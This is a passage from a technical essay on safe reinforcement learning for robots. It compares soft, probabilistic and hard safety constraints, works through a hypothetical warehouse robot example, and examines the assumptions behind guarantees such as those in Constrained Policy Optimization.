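The first demonstration used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, moving in two dimensions. The controller had to bring it to a stable hover without crossing a diagonal boundary. Its prior model deliberately overstated the drone's mass and moment of inertia (resistance to rotation) by 50%. An ordinary predictive controller used this model without correcting it. Because the real drone was lighter than the model assumed, the same thrust accelerated it more, so it strayed from the shallow path the controller had predicted and quickly crossed the boundary.

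The other controller corrected the model with a Gaussian process. Brunke and colleagues fitted its settings on 800 randomly selected pairs of states and actions, equivalent to 80 seconds of flight. The controller stabilised the drone, keeping a distance from the boundary proportional to the 95% confidence interval of its predictions and never crossing it.

This is Level II in form, since the margin comes from a probability. However, staying within the boundary on a flight doesn't prove that the probability is correct. To run fast enough, the method also relies on approximations, such as treating the uncertainty as fixed while it plans ahead. Brunke and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the survey that such approximations can lead to violations of the probabilistic constraints. The designer's constraint may therefore be at Level II even if the software does not fully satisfy it.

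For the second demonstration, they used the cart-pole, a standard test in which a cart moves along a track to balance a hinged pole. The cart had to stay within a section of the track. They compared three versions of PPO, each with 10 random seeds. The first ignored the limit. The second used cost shaping, which adds a penalty when the cart gets close to the limit. The third had a safety layer, which learns a linear approximation of the constraint and replaces each proposed action with the closest one that satisfies this approximation.

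Each version trained on more than nine hours of simulated time. The two that accounted for the limit achieved the same performance after learning and had substantially fewer violations than plain PPO. The safety layer had fewer violations than cost shaping and learned just as quickly, though it needed careful tuning. Any violation ended the run, so the average number of violations per run was the share of runs that ended in a violation.

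Both constraint-aware versions come from the Level I family, so the difference in violations between them occurs within one level. The safety layer solves nearly the same optimisation problem as a safety filter, but it has no known model for determining which actions are safe and has to learn this from data. A Level I grade doesn't mean that a method performs badly in tests, and the order of the levels isn't a way to predict which of two methods will break a limit more often in a given simulator.

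In the third demonstration, a predictive safety filter corrected a poorly trained PPO controller on the cart-pole. Before allowing an action, such a filter checks that a sequence of further actions could still bring the system back to a known safe set. The PPO controller broke the constraints on its own, but the system stayed within them when the filter was added. The filter intervened early in the run and was most active when the cart-pole was about to cross a boundary or leave the set of states from which the filter could still return it to the safe set.

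The filter did not rely on PPO to satisfy the constraint, so the safety level applies to the combination of the two rather than to PPO itself. PPO on its own does not account for the constraint and doesn't reach even Level I. It reaches Level I with a penalty for violating the constraint, and can reach Level III with a filter that has a correct model and a correct bound on disturbances. Knowing that a robot uses PPO is therefore not enough to determine its level. The filter in this demonstration is based on a method for linear models, and a cart-pole is not linear, so a guarantee would hold only if the assumed disturbances cover the difference between the linear model and the cart-pole's actual dynamics.

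The demonstrations also give a rough idea of how much prior knowledge reduces the data a controller needs. The quadrotor's controller learned from a few minutes of data at most, while each PPO agent needed more than nine hours. This is only a rough comparison of the approaches' data requirements, although Brunke and colleagues present it as a fair one. The results come from different robots, and the quadrotor's controller started with a model, even if a wrong one.

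### Methods that do not fit their level

Brunke and colleagues define the levels precisely, but they mostly assign them to whole families of methods, with qualifiers such as "typically" and "usually". Some methods have a constraint that fits one level but appear in a part of the survey that suggests another.

SafeOpt, one of these, is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best settings of a system using a statistical model of how well each setting will work. An engineer might use it to tune a drone's controller without trying settings that would crash the drone. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to work out which settings are safe. It then picks out the safe settings that could enlarge the known safe set or turn out to be the best, and tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain.

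Brunke and colleagues discuss SafeOpt with the reinforcement learning methods that merely encourage safety, which would make it Level I. But they describe its safety requirement by citing Equations 3 and 4, which define Levels III and II. Two other methods in the same part of the survey also use probabilities. One allows only policies under which the agent can return to any state with at least a given probability. The other, SAVED, checks a chance constraint before exploring. These methods look more like Level II because of the form of their constraints.

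This happens because the survey classifies methods in two ways. Its equations define safety levels by the kind of constraint a method satisfies, while its families group methods by research tradition and the knowledge they start with. The two classifications usually agree, since a guarantee on every step is hard to prove without a model. When they disagree, as with SafeOpt, the constraint and its proof are a better guide than the family.

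The opposite problem arises with a quadrotor controller that combines adaptive control, which adjusts a controller's parameters while it operates, with a Gaussian process. The controller relies less on the learned correction when the Gaussian process's uncertainty is higher, and its designers tested it on real quadrotors. Brunke and colleagues grade its stability as Level III because of what they call a "stochastic stability analysis". Stochastic results usually bound what happens with a certain probability or on average, so the grade is hard to reconcile with Level III's requirement that an inequality hold at every step. In the next part of the survey, they give Level II to the stability guarantees of other controllers that use Gaussian processes.

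A controller can be proven stable and still violate a safety limit. For example, a robot can return reliably to its path after a disturbance but swing too close to someone on the way. Brunke and colleagues point out that some of the controllers they grade at Level II do not account for limits on the state or the action. The grade is correct for stability, but it does not assure that the robot will keep a safe distance from people.

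The levels also don't specify when an assurance begins, which matters to people near a robot while it trains. Equations 3 to 6 describe a run, and they apply equally to a run during training and to one after it. Brunke and colleagues give this information separately, in a table that distinguishes constraint satisfaction from stability, and safety during learning from safety after it. The safety critics SQRL, Recovery RL and Conservative Safety Critics are all at Level I, but the table lists the first two as satisfying constraints after learning and the third as satisfying them both during and after it.

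### What other authors mean by "hard"

Brunke and colleagues use "hard constraint" for a limit that the system respects at every step. In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández use the term for a minimum expected return, $\mathbb{E}(R) \ge \alpha$. If cost is defined as negative reward and the budget as $-\alpha$, this requirement becomes Equation 6, which is at the lowest level of Brunke and colleagues' 2021 survey.

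García and Fernández have a reason for the word. They contrast this constraint, which they say "cannot be violated", with a chance constraint:

$$
P\big(\mathbb{E}(R) \ge \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon .
$$

They call a constraint hard if the policy must meet the threshold, even when the threshold applies only to an average. Their chance constraint also differs from Equation 4. It applies to an expected return, which is already an average over runs and so can be random only if something else is uncertain, such as the model of the environment. A developer who quotes 99% could therefore mean that the average is 99% likely to be acceptable, as in their constraint, or that the robot is 99% likely to respect its limit at a given step, as in Equation 4.

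Later authors have changed the meaning of the levels even when borrowing them directly. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, take their three types of constraint from Brunke and colleagues, whom they cite. Two of their definitions are close to the original: soft constraints encourage safety without an explicit guarantee, and probabilistic constraints limit the probability of a violation. But they define hard constraints as those that a method actively enforces during training, which the original definition doesn't mention. Elsewhere in their survey, they say that hard constraints aim to guarantee safety throughout training and deployment.

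They distinguish hard from soft methods mainly by whether something changes the agent's actions while it explores. A hard method intervenes, while a soft method lets the agent act and is meant to produce a safe final policy. This distinction is useful for anyone near a robot in training, but it describes a mechanism, which can intervene and still fail. For example, a filter with a poor model could count as hard because it actively enforces the constraint, even though it would not meet Equation 3.

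The difficulty shows in their own classification, which puts three methods at one level in the discussion and another in the summary table. They introduce a shielding method by Li and Bastani, which uses backup policies and a Gaussian process, as an example of probabilistic guarantees, but the table lists it under hard constraints. They discuss Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, which trains a backup policy in simulation and refines it before deployment, among the soft methods, but the table also lists it under hard constraints. A third method, which uses barrier functions designed to tolerate model errors, is an example of hard constraints in the discussion but is listed under soft constraints in the table.

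Like Brunke and colleagues, Guerrier and colleagues classify Constrained Policy Optimization and safety critics, the methods that matter most for deep reinforcement learning, as soft. They observe that hard and probabilistic guarantees generally depend on a model of the system, either known in advance or learned, and that the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. A method that learns its policy without a model can still have such a guarantee if the designer adds a model just for safety.

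*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025, revised 2026) calls Brunke and colleagues' levels "excellent categorizations", but its own definition of safety has no levels. It defines a system as safe if the system never enters a set of unsafe states after starting from an allowed state. Only Level III fully meets this definition, because a system that respects its limit with probability 0.999 at each step may still enter the unsafe set.

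They also describe a 2021 classification by Liu and colleagues that separates cumulative constraints, such as the one on expected total cost, from instantaneous ones, such as a minimum distance at every step. These terms describe what a limit applies to, not how firmly a method upholds it. An instantaneous constraint can be at any of the three levels, depending on whether the method penalises violations, limits their probability or excludes them.

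Kushwaha and Biron review a wider range of methods than their definition of safety suggests. Some put a barrier function into the agent's reward, some use one to train the policy or a critic, and some build one into a safety filter. A barrier function in the reward discourages unsafe actions, which is Level I. If the model and the bound on disturbances are correct, the same function in a filter can exclude those actions, which is Level III.

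## What each kind of constraint says about a single run

Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot cuts its budget from 25 to 1. Runs still last 1,000 steps, and each step too close to a person still adds 1 to the cost. Two different policies meet the new budget exactly. Policy A comes too close for one step in every run. Policy B keeps its distance in 99% of runs but comes too close for 100 steps in the other 1%, which gives an expected cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1.

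A worker who shares an aisle with the robot for one run is certain to experience a violation under policy A and has a 1% chance of experiencing one under policy B. But a bad run under policy B is much worse. If each step takes a tenth of a second, the robot is too close for ten seconds in total, compared with a tenth of a second in a run under policy A.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures how bad the worst runs are. At the 1% level, it is the average cost of the 1% of runs with the highest cost, which is 1 for policy A and 100 for policy B. A designer may want this figure as well as the chance of a violation, because that chance doesn't measure how bad the violations are. For example, a third policy, C, breaks the limit in 1% of runs, as B does, but in those runs it stays too close for all 1,000 steps.

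| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1 step in every run | 100 steps in 1% of runs | 1,000 steps in 1% of runs |
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Runs with a violation | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean cost of the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

A and B meet the budget of 1. B and C meet a chance constraint that allows violations in at most 1% of runs. Only A meets a limit of 10 on CVaR, and none of the three meets a hard constraint.

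*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) describes chance constraints as stronger than expected-cost constraints because they directly limit the probability of a high-cost run. This holds for policy A, which meets the expected-cost budget but fails the chance constraint. However, policy C passes the chance constraint with ten times the permitted expected cost. Once a run has broken the limit, further violations in that run make no difference to a chance constraint.

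### From an average to a probability

Markov's inequality turns a limit on an average into a limit on a probability. Let $C$ be the total cost of a run, which is never negative, and let $a$ be any positive number. In runs where the cost reaches $a$, $C$ is at least $a$, and in all other runs it is at least 0. The average over all runs is therefore at least $a$ times the share of runs that reach it:

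$$
\mathbb{E}[C] \ge a\,\Pr(C \ge a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Pr(C \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}.
$$

With an expected cost of 1, at most 1% of runs can have a cost of 100 or more. Policy B reaches that bound, so no tighter bound can be proved from the average alone. For a single violation, $a$ is 1 and the bound is 100%, so every run could contain a violation, as every run of policy A does. Under the original budget of 25, the robot could come too close at every step in 2.5% of its runs.

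A limit on average cost also limits CVaR. The costliest 1% of runs contribute a hundredth of their mean cost to the overall average, so a budget of 1 keeps CVaR at or below 100, with Policy B again the extreme case.

If the designer lowers the budget to 0.01, the bound for $a = 1$ falls to 1%. Every run with a violation has a cost of at least 1, so at most 1% of runs can contain a violation. This is still an expected-cost constraint, which belongs to the lowest of Brunke and colleagues' levels, but it now implies a chance constraint on the whole run. To judge how strong a constraint is, a reader therefore needs to know the budget and the size of the costs as well as the constraint's form. The 1% limit would not hold if smaller violations had smaller costs. If a slight intrusion had a cost of only 0.01, the robot could commit one in every run and stay within the budget.

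Enforcing a chance constraint through Markov's inequality can reduce reward, because the budget has to be low enough for the worst-case distribution of costs. Lu and Yi measured this loss on a simulated battery in a small electricity network, where the cost was the severity of line overloads. They allowed the total cost to exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of runs. By Markov's inequality, an expected cost of at most 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 guarantees this. The best policy under that budget earned a reward of 4.455, which is 0.2% less than the 4.464 earned by the best policy under the chance constraint itself.

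The loss was larger in an artificial problem with ten states, one of which was bad. The chance constraint allowed a 13% probability of a total cost above 0.5, which Markov's inequality turns into a budget of 0.065 for the expected total cost. Policies learned under that budget earned about 11% less than the best policy under the chance constraint. A run that reached the bad state early had a total cost of almost twice the threshold, so the expected cost reached the budget when well under 13% of runs exceeded the threshold.

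### What discounting does to the cap

The 1% cap on violations holds only if costs are undiscounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that comes too close to someone at step 500 of every run has an expected discounted cost of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066, which meets a budget of 0.01. The robot could also spend the last 100 steps of every run too close to someone, since the discounted costs of those violations add up to only about 0.0074.

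The designer could restore the cap by lowering the budget until the cap holds even for a violation at the last step. That requires a budget of $0.01 \times 0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00000043, which is hardly usable because it would allow a violation at the first step in only about one run in 2.3 million.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) gives a more exact reading for tasks where the first violation ends the run and costs 1. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of a violation, as it was for Geibel and Wysotzki's error states. With discounting it becomes

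$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right] = 1-(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,\Pr(\text{no violation up to step } h).
$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^h$ add up to 1 and can be read as the probabilities that a run stops after step $h$. The right-hand side is then the probability of a violation in a run that stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, such a run lasts 100 steps on average, a tenth of the robot's actual run. A discounted budget of 0.01 therefore limits the chance of failure to 1% over a run of this random length.

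Chance constraints can have the same problem. Lu and Yi limit the probability that the discounted total exceeds a threshold. In their ten-state problem, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5, so a visit to the bad state counts as a violation at step 13 (0.513) but not at step 14 (0.488). Few runs last that long, so the omission matters little there. For the warehouse robot, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same threshold, a single violation after step 68 would not count.

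Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the requirement without discounting. They limit the probability that the robot leaves its safe set at any step of the run:

$$
\Pr\big(s_t \text{ is safe at every step } t\big) \ge 1-\delta .
$$

They give collision avoidance as an example of a requirement that engineers naturally express this way. They also note that a suitable expected-cost constraint can imply this one but is not equivalent to it. The warehouse robot's budget of 0.01 is one such expected-cost constraint.

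### Per step and per run

Brunke and colleagues' chance constraint applies to each step separately, which makes it much weaker than the same constraint on a whole run. Suppose the warehouse robot keeps its distance with probability 0.99 at every step, and violations at different steps are independent. The probability of a 1,000-step run with no violations is then $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%, and the average run contains ten violations.

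Real violations are rarely independent, because a robot that is too close at one step will probably still be too close at the next. This makes a per-step figure hard to interpret. Policy C is too close at any given step in 1% of runs, so it satisfies the constraint of 0.99 per step, and 99% of its runs are clean. A policy that comes too close at exactly ten random steps in every run satisfies the same constraint but has no clean runs. Policy A satisfies even a constraint of 0.999 per step if its one violation is equally likely to come at any of the 1,000 steps.

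To get from steps to runs without assuming independence, engineers use the union bound. If $V_k$ is a violation at step $k$, then

$$
\Pr(V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or } V_{1000}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{1000}\Pr(V_k).
$$

This follows from Markov's inequality. The sum on the right is the expected number of violations in a run, and the chance of at least one violation can't exceed it. To ensure that 99% of runs have no violations, the designer can divide the permitted 1% equally among the 1,000 steps. That leaves 0.00001 for each step, so the robot must keep its distance with probability 0.99999 at every step. A second safety limit would halve the share to 0.000005 for each limit at each step.

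If violations are independent, the union bound is only slightly too high. A 0.99999 probability of safety at each step gives violations in 0.995% of runs, compared with a bound of 1%. When violations cluster, the bound can be far too high. Policy B has an expected cost of 1, so the bound is 100% of runs, but only 1% of its runs contain violations.

With per-step probabilities, a higher-level constraint is also not always stricter than a lower-level one. A requirement of 0.99 per step is a Level II constraint but allows an expected cost of 10, while a budget of 1 is a Level I constraint and allows a tenth of that. The budget does not imply the per-step constraint either, because a policy that always breaks the limit, but only at step 500, meets the budget and fails the per-step constraint.

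### Probability one and every possible disturbance

The probability in a chance constraint depends on how often each disturbance occurs, whereas a hard constraint, as engineers use it in robust control, depends only on which disturbances the system must withstand. Brunke and colleagues nevertheless describe a chance constraint with a probability of 1 as identical to a hard constraint.

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, shows the difference clearly because it has no largest value. Suppose that at each step it pushes the robot off its path with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and that the controller corrects the error before the next step. The planner adds 5 centimetres to the required distance. The probability of an error of more than 5 centimetres towards the person is then about 0.0000003 at each step. By the union bound, such an error happens in at most about one in 3,500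 runs.

Doubling the margin to 10 centimetres makes a violation so unlikely that nobody would expect to see one, but no finite margin brings the probability to zero. A large enough error would exceed any margin, so no controller can satisfy the limit under every possible disturbance.

Robust methods avoid this problem by assuming that disturbances are bounded. If the designer assumes that no error exceeds 5 centimetres, the robot with the 5-centimetre margin satisfies a hard constraint for every error within that bound. If the errors are Gaussian, the same robot has a probability of at least 99.97% of completing a run without violating the constraint. An engineer could truthfully give either description, provided it included the assumption.

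One advantage of a bounded set is that nobody needs to know how often each disturbance occurs. If a sloping floor pushed the robot 4 centimetres towards the person at every step, the hard guarantee would still hold, but the probability calculated from the bell curve would no longer apply.

### Confidence in the learning

Vignola and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, so their algorithm cannot offer a hard constraint on a limit that the noise could push the robot across. Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the learning process produces policies whose expected cost is within the budget, in every training episode and at the end. This is different from the probability that a single run never crosses the limit.

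The two $\delta$'s correspond to two ways learning can go wrong. The true dynamics may lie outside the range that is plausible under the statistical model, or none of the sampled models may be close enough to the true dynamics. Each has probability at most $\delta$.

With $\delta = 0.005$, the developers of the warehouse robot could claim 99% confidence in its safety. Learning could still count as successful in the theorem's sense if it produced policy A, which breaks the limit in every run. A worker might therefore be misled by the claim if they took it to mean that 99% of runs are free of violations.

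If learning has succeeded, Markov's inequality limits the chance of a run with 100 or more violations to 1%. If learning has failed, which happens with a probability of at most 1%, that limit does not apply. The overall chance of such a run is therefore below 2%.

This total does not distinguish chance events within a run, which average out over repeated runs, from a failure in learning, which does not. If a company trains one policy and installs it in 500 robots, a failure in learning affects all of them.

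In this method, the number of models needed grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Suppose each sampled model has a probability $p$ of being close enough to the true dynamics. The probability that none of the $M$ models is close enough is $(1-p)^M$, and the designer chooses $M$ to bring this below $\delta$. If $p$ is one in 10,000, then $\delta = 0.005$ requires about 53,000 models. Making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller raises the number only to about 99,000.

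The theorem requires many more models for larger problems because Vignola and colleagues' lower bound on $p$ falls exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. Doubling the number of quantities would lower the bound from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, and $\delta = 0.005$ would then require about 530 million models.

Small errors in a model also accumulate over a run, so the permitted error is inversely proportional to the square of the run's length. For a warehouse robot with four quantities in its state, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a budget of 1 for a run of 1,000 steps, at least one sampled model would have to predict each quantity to within 0.000000005. Both requirements are for the worst case.

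Other methods give confidence that the learned result keeps the probability of a violation, rather than an average, within a limit. In scenario optimisation, an older technique that Vignola and colleagues compare with their own, the designer samples possible situations and finds a decision that works in all of them. With high confidence over the samples, that decision has a small probability of violating the constraint in a new situation from the same distribution.

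Mestres and colleagues show a similar result for policies that learn by trial. Over $K$ updates of the policy, the probability of an unsafe run exceeds its limit by no more than a certain amount, with confidence of at least $1-K\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ is the chance that the estimates behind one update are too inaccurate. The union bound applies again here, over training instead of over a run, so each extra update lowers the guaranteed confidence by $\bar\delta$.

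The number of runs needed before each update has two lower bounds. The first depends on how accurately the algorithm must estimate the probability of an unsafe run. For an accuracy of $\epsilon$, it is $2\log(4/\bar\delta)/\epsilon^2$, which is about 180,000 runs per update with 100 updates, 95% confidence overall and an accuracy of one percentage point. The second concerns the direction of the update and grows with the number of policy parameters, so it could be far larger for a neural network.

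An $\epsilon$ of one percentage point is also too large for a limit of 1%. If the designer wants the limit satisfied exactly, Mestres and colleagues suggest tightening it by the permitted excess, which is at least $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at one point, that would reduce the 1% limit to zero or below.

### Certifying the probability of a bad run

Lu and Yi certify the probability that a run's discounted cost exceeds its threshold. This is harder than bounding the expected cost. The expected total is the sum of the expected costs of the steps, so an algorithm can work on it one step at a time, but whether a run exceeds its threshold depends on all its steps together.

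Their solution is to keep track of the remaining budget. At each step the algorithm needs to know only the state $s$, the amount $b$ that the run may still spend, and the time $h$. The probability $q$ that the budget will run out then satisfies

$$
q(s,b,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, q(s',b',h+1),
$$

where $a$ is the policy's action, $b'$ is what remains after paying for it, and $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state. At the final step, $q$ is 1 if the budget is overspent and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from there gives the probability for the whole run.

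Lu and Yi keep the table finite by rounding each charge up and the initial budget down. They also reserve a small part of the budget for costs beyond the final step, which discounting has made negligible. These choices can make a policy look more dangerous than it is, but never safer.

$P$ is unknown, so the algorithm samples next states for every state-action pair and finds the probabilities consistent with the samples. It uses the least favourable of these in each calculation. If the true probabilities are among them, the result is an upper limit on the danger of every policy in the table's class at once. The certificate therefore still applies when the algorithm uses the data to pick the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that pass.

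The resulting guarantee contains both kinds of probability. With high confidence over the samples, the chosen policy exceeds the threshold in at most a share $\delta$ of its runs. Lu and Yi use $\delta$ for this permitted share of bad runs, whereas Vignola and colleagues use it for the probability that learning fails.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples that Lu and Yi's algorithm needs for each combination of state and action is

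$$
\frac{L^3}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{L}{\rho^2}, \qquad\text{with}\qquad L=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.
$$

When $\gamma$ is 0.99, $L$ is 100. The first term counts the samples needed to get a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The second counts those needed for the safety certificate, where $\rho$ is the margin by which the policies used for comparison stay below the permitted probability. Halving $\rho$ quadruples the second term. Lu and Yi also prove that no method of this type can succeed with substantially fewer samples in the worst case.

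For the warehouse robot, a limit of 1% might have a margin of 0.1 percentage points. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term alone then comes to about 100 million samples for each combination of state and action. The robot's table has ten billion rows, so the total would be about $10^{18}$ samples for every available action. Lu and Yi also assume that a planner can find the best certified policy, though they prove that finding the best deterministic policy under such a constraint is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

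The method works well on small problems. The electricity network had 176 states and five actions, or 880 state-action pairs. With 1,000 samples or fewer per pair, the algorithm could not certify any policy and returned none. With 1,500 it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000, or 4.4 million samples in all, it found the best policy every time. All 599 policies it returned in the experiment satisfied the chance constraint.

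The comparison method, which used Markov's inequality and the budget of 0.045, returned no policies with 10,000 samples per combination and returned its first with 20,000. In this experiment, certifying the probability directly therefore took less data than certifying it through the average, although the average is easier to calculate.

### What test runs establish

A developer can also estimate the probability of a violation by running the finished policy many times. If each run contains a violation with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs contain none is $(1-p)^n$. Values of $p$ that make this chance smaller than 5% are hard to reconcile with a clean record. The largest value that remains is

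$$
p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.
$$

After 1,000 runs without a violation, the developer can be 95% confident that violations occur in no more than about 0.3% of runs. At the same confidence level, showing that the rate is at most 1% takes 299 clean runs, and showing that it is at most one in a million takes about three million. A single violation in 1,000 runs raises the upper limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

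The same 1,000 clean runs don't establish that the expected cost is at most 1. Violations might occur in 0.3% of runs, and each of those runs might have a cost of 1,000, as under policy C, so the expected cost could be as high as 3. Without knowing more about how high a bad run's cost can be, the developer would need about 3,000 clean runs to confirm the budget.

Averages from small tests are even less reliable when cost is concentrated in a few runs. A policy that comes too close for 100 steps in 2% of its runs has an expected cost of 2, twice the budget. But a test of 128 runs, the number Tomilin and colleagues used, would include at most one bad run about 27% of the time. The measured average would then be 0.78 or 0, and the policy would pass.

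When some violations are acceptable, the developer has to measure their rate, which takes many more runs than a test that allows no violations. Lu and Yi trained a policy on their ten-state problem without building a model, using 168 million runs. They then tested it on 602,267 new runs, the number their theorem requires for 95% confidence and a margin of 0.175 percentage points. The policy exceeded the threshold in 12.62% of the test runs. Adding the margin gave 12.79%, just below the limit of 13%, so the policy passed. Its true rate, which they could calculate because the problem was artificial, was 12.60%.

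The new runs matter because a test used to choose a policy can't also certify it in this simple way. Suppose a developer tests 20 policies, each with a violation in 0.3% of runs, and keeps one that completes 1,000 runs without any. Each policy has about a 5% chance of doing this, so the chance that at least one does it by luck is about 64%. The developer would then wrongly report 95% confidence that the chosen policy's violation rate is below 0.3%. Lu and Yi's procedure chooses the policy first and tests it afterwards, and if the policy fails, the algorithm reports the question as unresolved.

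## The conditions on which a guarantee depends

Suppose the developers of the warehouse robot announce that 99% of its runs will contain no violation. This gives the kind of constraint and the probability, but a worker in the aisle would still need to know four things. Does the claim apply during training, after deployment, or both? Does it describe the real robot or a model of it? What has to be true for the claim to hold? Did the developers prove it for the software on the robot, or for an idealised algorithm that the software approximates?

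A safety level is incomplete without these answers, because a guarantee can fail on one of them even when the other three are satisfactory. Two methods at the same level may also rest on very different assumptions.

### The bound in Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization, from 2017, is an old but still useful example because Achiam and colleagues published the theorem, the approximations in their program and their settings together. In one passage they write that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", but in the abstract they promise only near-constraint satisfaction at each update. The two claims differ by the excess over the budget that their bound permits, $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

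The excess arises because the algorithm has to predict the expected discounted cost $J_C(\pi')$ of a new policy $\pi'$ from runs of the old policy $\pi$. It does so by keeping the states that $\pi$ visits and changing only the actions:

$$
J_C(\pi') \approx J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C(s,a)\big].
$$

The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the change in expected discounted future cost if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ once and otherwise follows $\pi$. If cutting a corner has a cost advantage of 0.2, cutting it once adds 0.2 to the expected discounted cost from there. The algorithm accepts $\pi'$ only if its predicted cost is within the budget.

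The prediction can be wrong because a robot that starts cutting corners also ends up in places where the old policy rarely went. The terms of the excess limit this error:

- $\delta$ is the step size. It limits how far the action probabilities may move in one update, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits. With $\delta = 0.01$, the probability of any set of actions changes by at most about 7 percentage points on average.
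- $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ accounts for time. A different action at one step changes the states at later steps, and the resulting errors add up over the run. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this factor is 9,900.
- $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that $\pi'$ has in any state.

With these values the permitted excess is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$, so the bound is uninformative for a budget of 25 unless $\epsilon$ is very small. The paper's experiments use a $\gamma$ of 0.995, which raises the excess to about 5,600 times $\epsilon$, and smaller budgets, from 0.1 to 10. To keep the excess to 10, $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.0018.

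The value of $\epsilon$ could be that small if the old and new policies nearly agreed in every state, but the step size doesn't ensure this. The step size limits the average difference between the policies over the states that the old policy visits, while $\epsilon$ is a maximum over all states. The new policy may behave completely differently in a corner of the warehouse that the robot almost never enters. The algorithm also doesn't measure $\epsilon$.

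Smaller steps would tighten the bound, but only slowly, because the excess depends on the square root of $\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, limiting the excess to 1 requires a step size of about 0.000000005, two million times smaller than 0.01. The stricter of the paper's two update rules is impractical for the same reason, since it counts the possible prediction error against the budget before accepting a policy. The practical rule leaves the error out, and the theorem limits how far the policy can then exceed the budget.

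The bound describes the worst case, so a loose bound doesn't mean that costs will be high. The excess also doesn't build up from update to update, because each update starts again from the current policy's cost. In the paper's experiments on its two simplest tasks, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit, but the theorem didn't guarantee this, because its bound would have allowed nearly any result.

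### From the theorem to the program

The theorem also assumes an exact solution of each update, which the program doesn't compute.

| In the theorem | In the program |
|---|---|
| The expected cost of the current policy | An average over a batch of 50,000 or 100,000 steps |
| Exact cost advantages | Estimates that rely on a neural network |
| The predicted cost of each possible new policy | A linear approximation around the current policy |
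| The exact limit on the change in action probabilities | A second-order approximation |
| An exact solution | An approximate one, which the program shrinks until the estimated constraints hold |
| An update that meets the constraint | A recovery step that only reduces cost, if no such update exists |

Some of these substitutions affect safety directly. For a simulated humanoid whose runs last 1,000 steps, a batch of 50,000 steps contains only 50 runs, so the average can easily miss a rare but costly run. In the more complex tasks, Achiam and colleagues also had to adjust how the program estimates cost advantages. With one setting, it greatly overestimated how strongly cost depended on the policy and took unsafe steps. They found a better value by trying three, because the theorem has no term for this setting.

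Because of these approximations, they added a safety margin. A second network predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and the program adds this probability to the cost. Since the addition is never negative, a policy that keeps the sum within the budget also keeps the original cost within it. In their tests, the margin almost completely offset the approximation errors. It is sensible engineering, like the 5 centimetres added to the robot's required distance, but the theorem doesn't determine its size.

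A complete claim for this method would be that, if the program solves each training update exactly, the expected discounted cost after every update stays within the budget plus a stated excess. The program doesn't solve the updates exactly, so the only assurance for the software is its results on simulated robots.

### Approximations at higher levels

Chance constraints have the same problem. In predictive controllers that use a Gaussian process, like the one on the simulated quadrotor, the approximations that can break a Level II constraint come largely from planning more than one step ahead. The Gaussian process describes the uncertainty about the next step with a bell curve. To plan further ahead, the controller must pass this curve through the equations of motion, and unless they are linear, the result is no longer a bell curve. Controllers therefore approximate the result, and Brunke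 and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as treating the equations as linear near the planned path.

A linear approximation can understate risk even when the model of the robot is correct. Suppose the warehouse robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$ metres per second. Its speed a few steps ahead is uncertain, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Under the linear approximation, the braking distance has a mean of 0.5 metres and a standard deviation of 0.2, so a planner set to 99% certainty allows about 0.965 metres. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the robot would need more than 0.965 metres about 2.6% of the time, rather than the intended 1%.

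Even without randomness, a hard constraint can fail when a controller derived in continuous time runs on a computer that reads the sensors and updates the command at intervals, as engineers often arrange. For example, constraint-manifold methods represent a limit as a surface in the space of the robot's states and let the agent choose only motions along that surface, so in continuous time the robot never crosses it. But a computer holds each command until the next update, so the robot moves in short straight lines instead of following the curve of the surface, and it can cross the limit.

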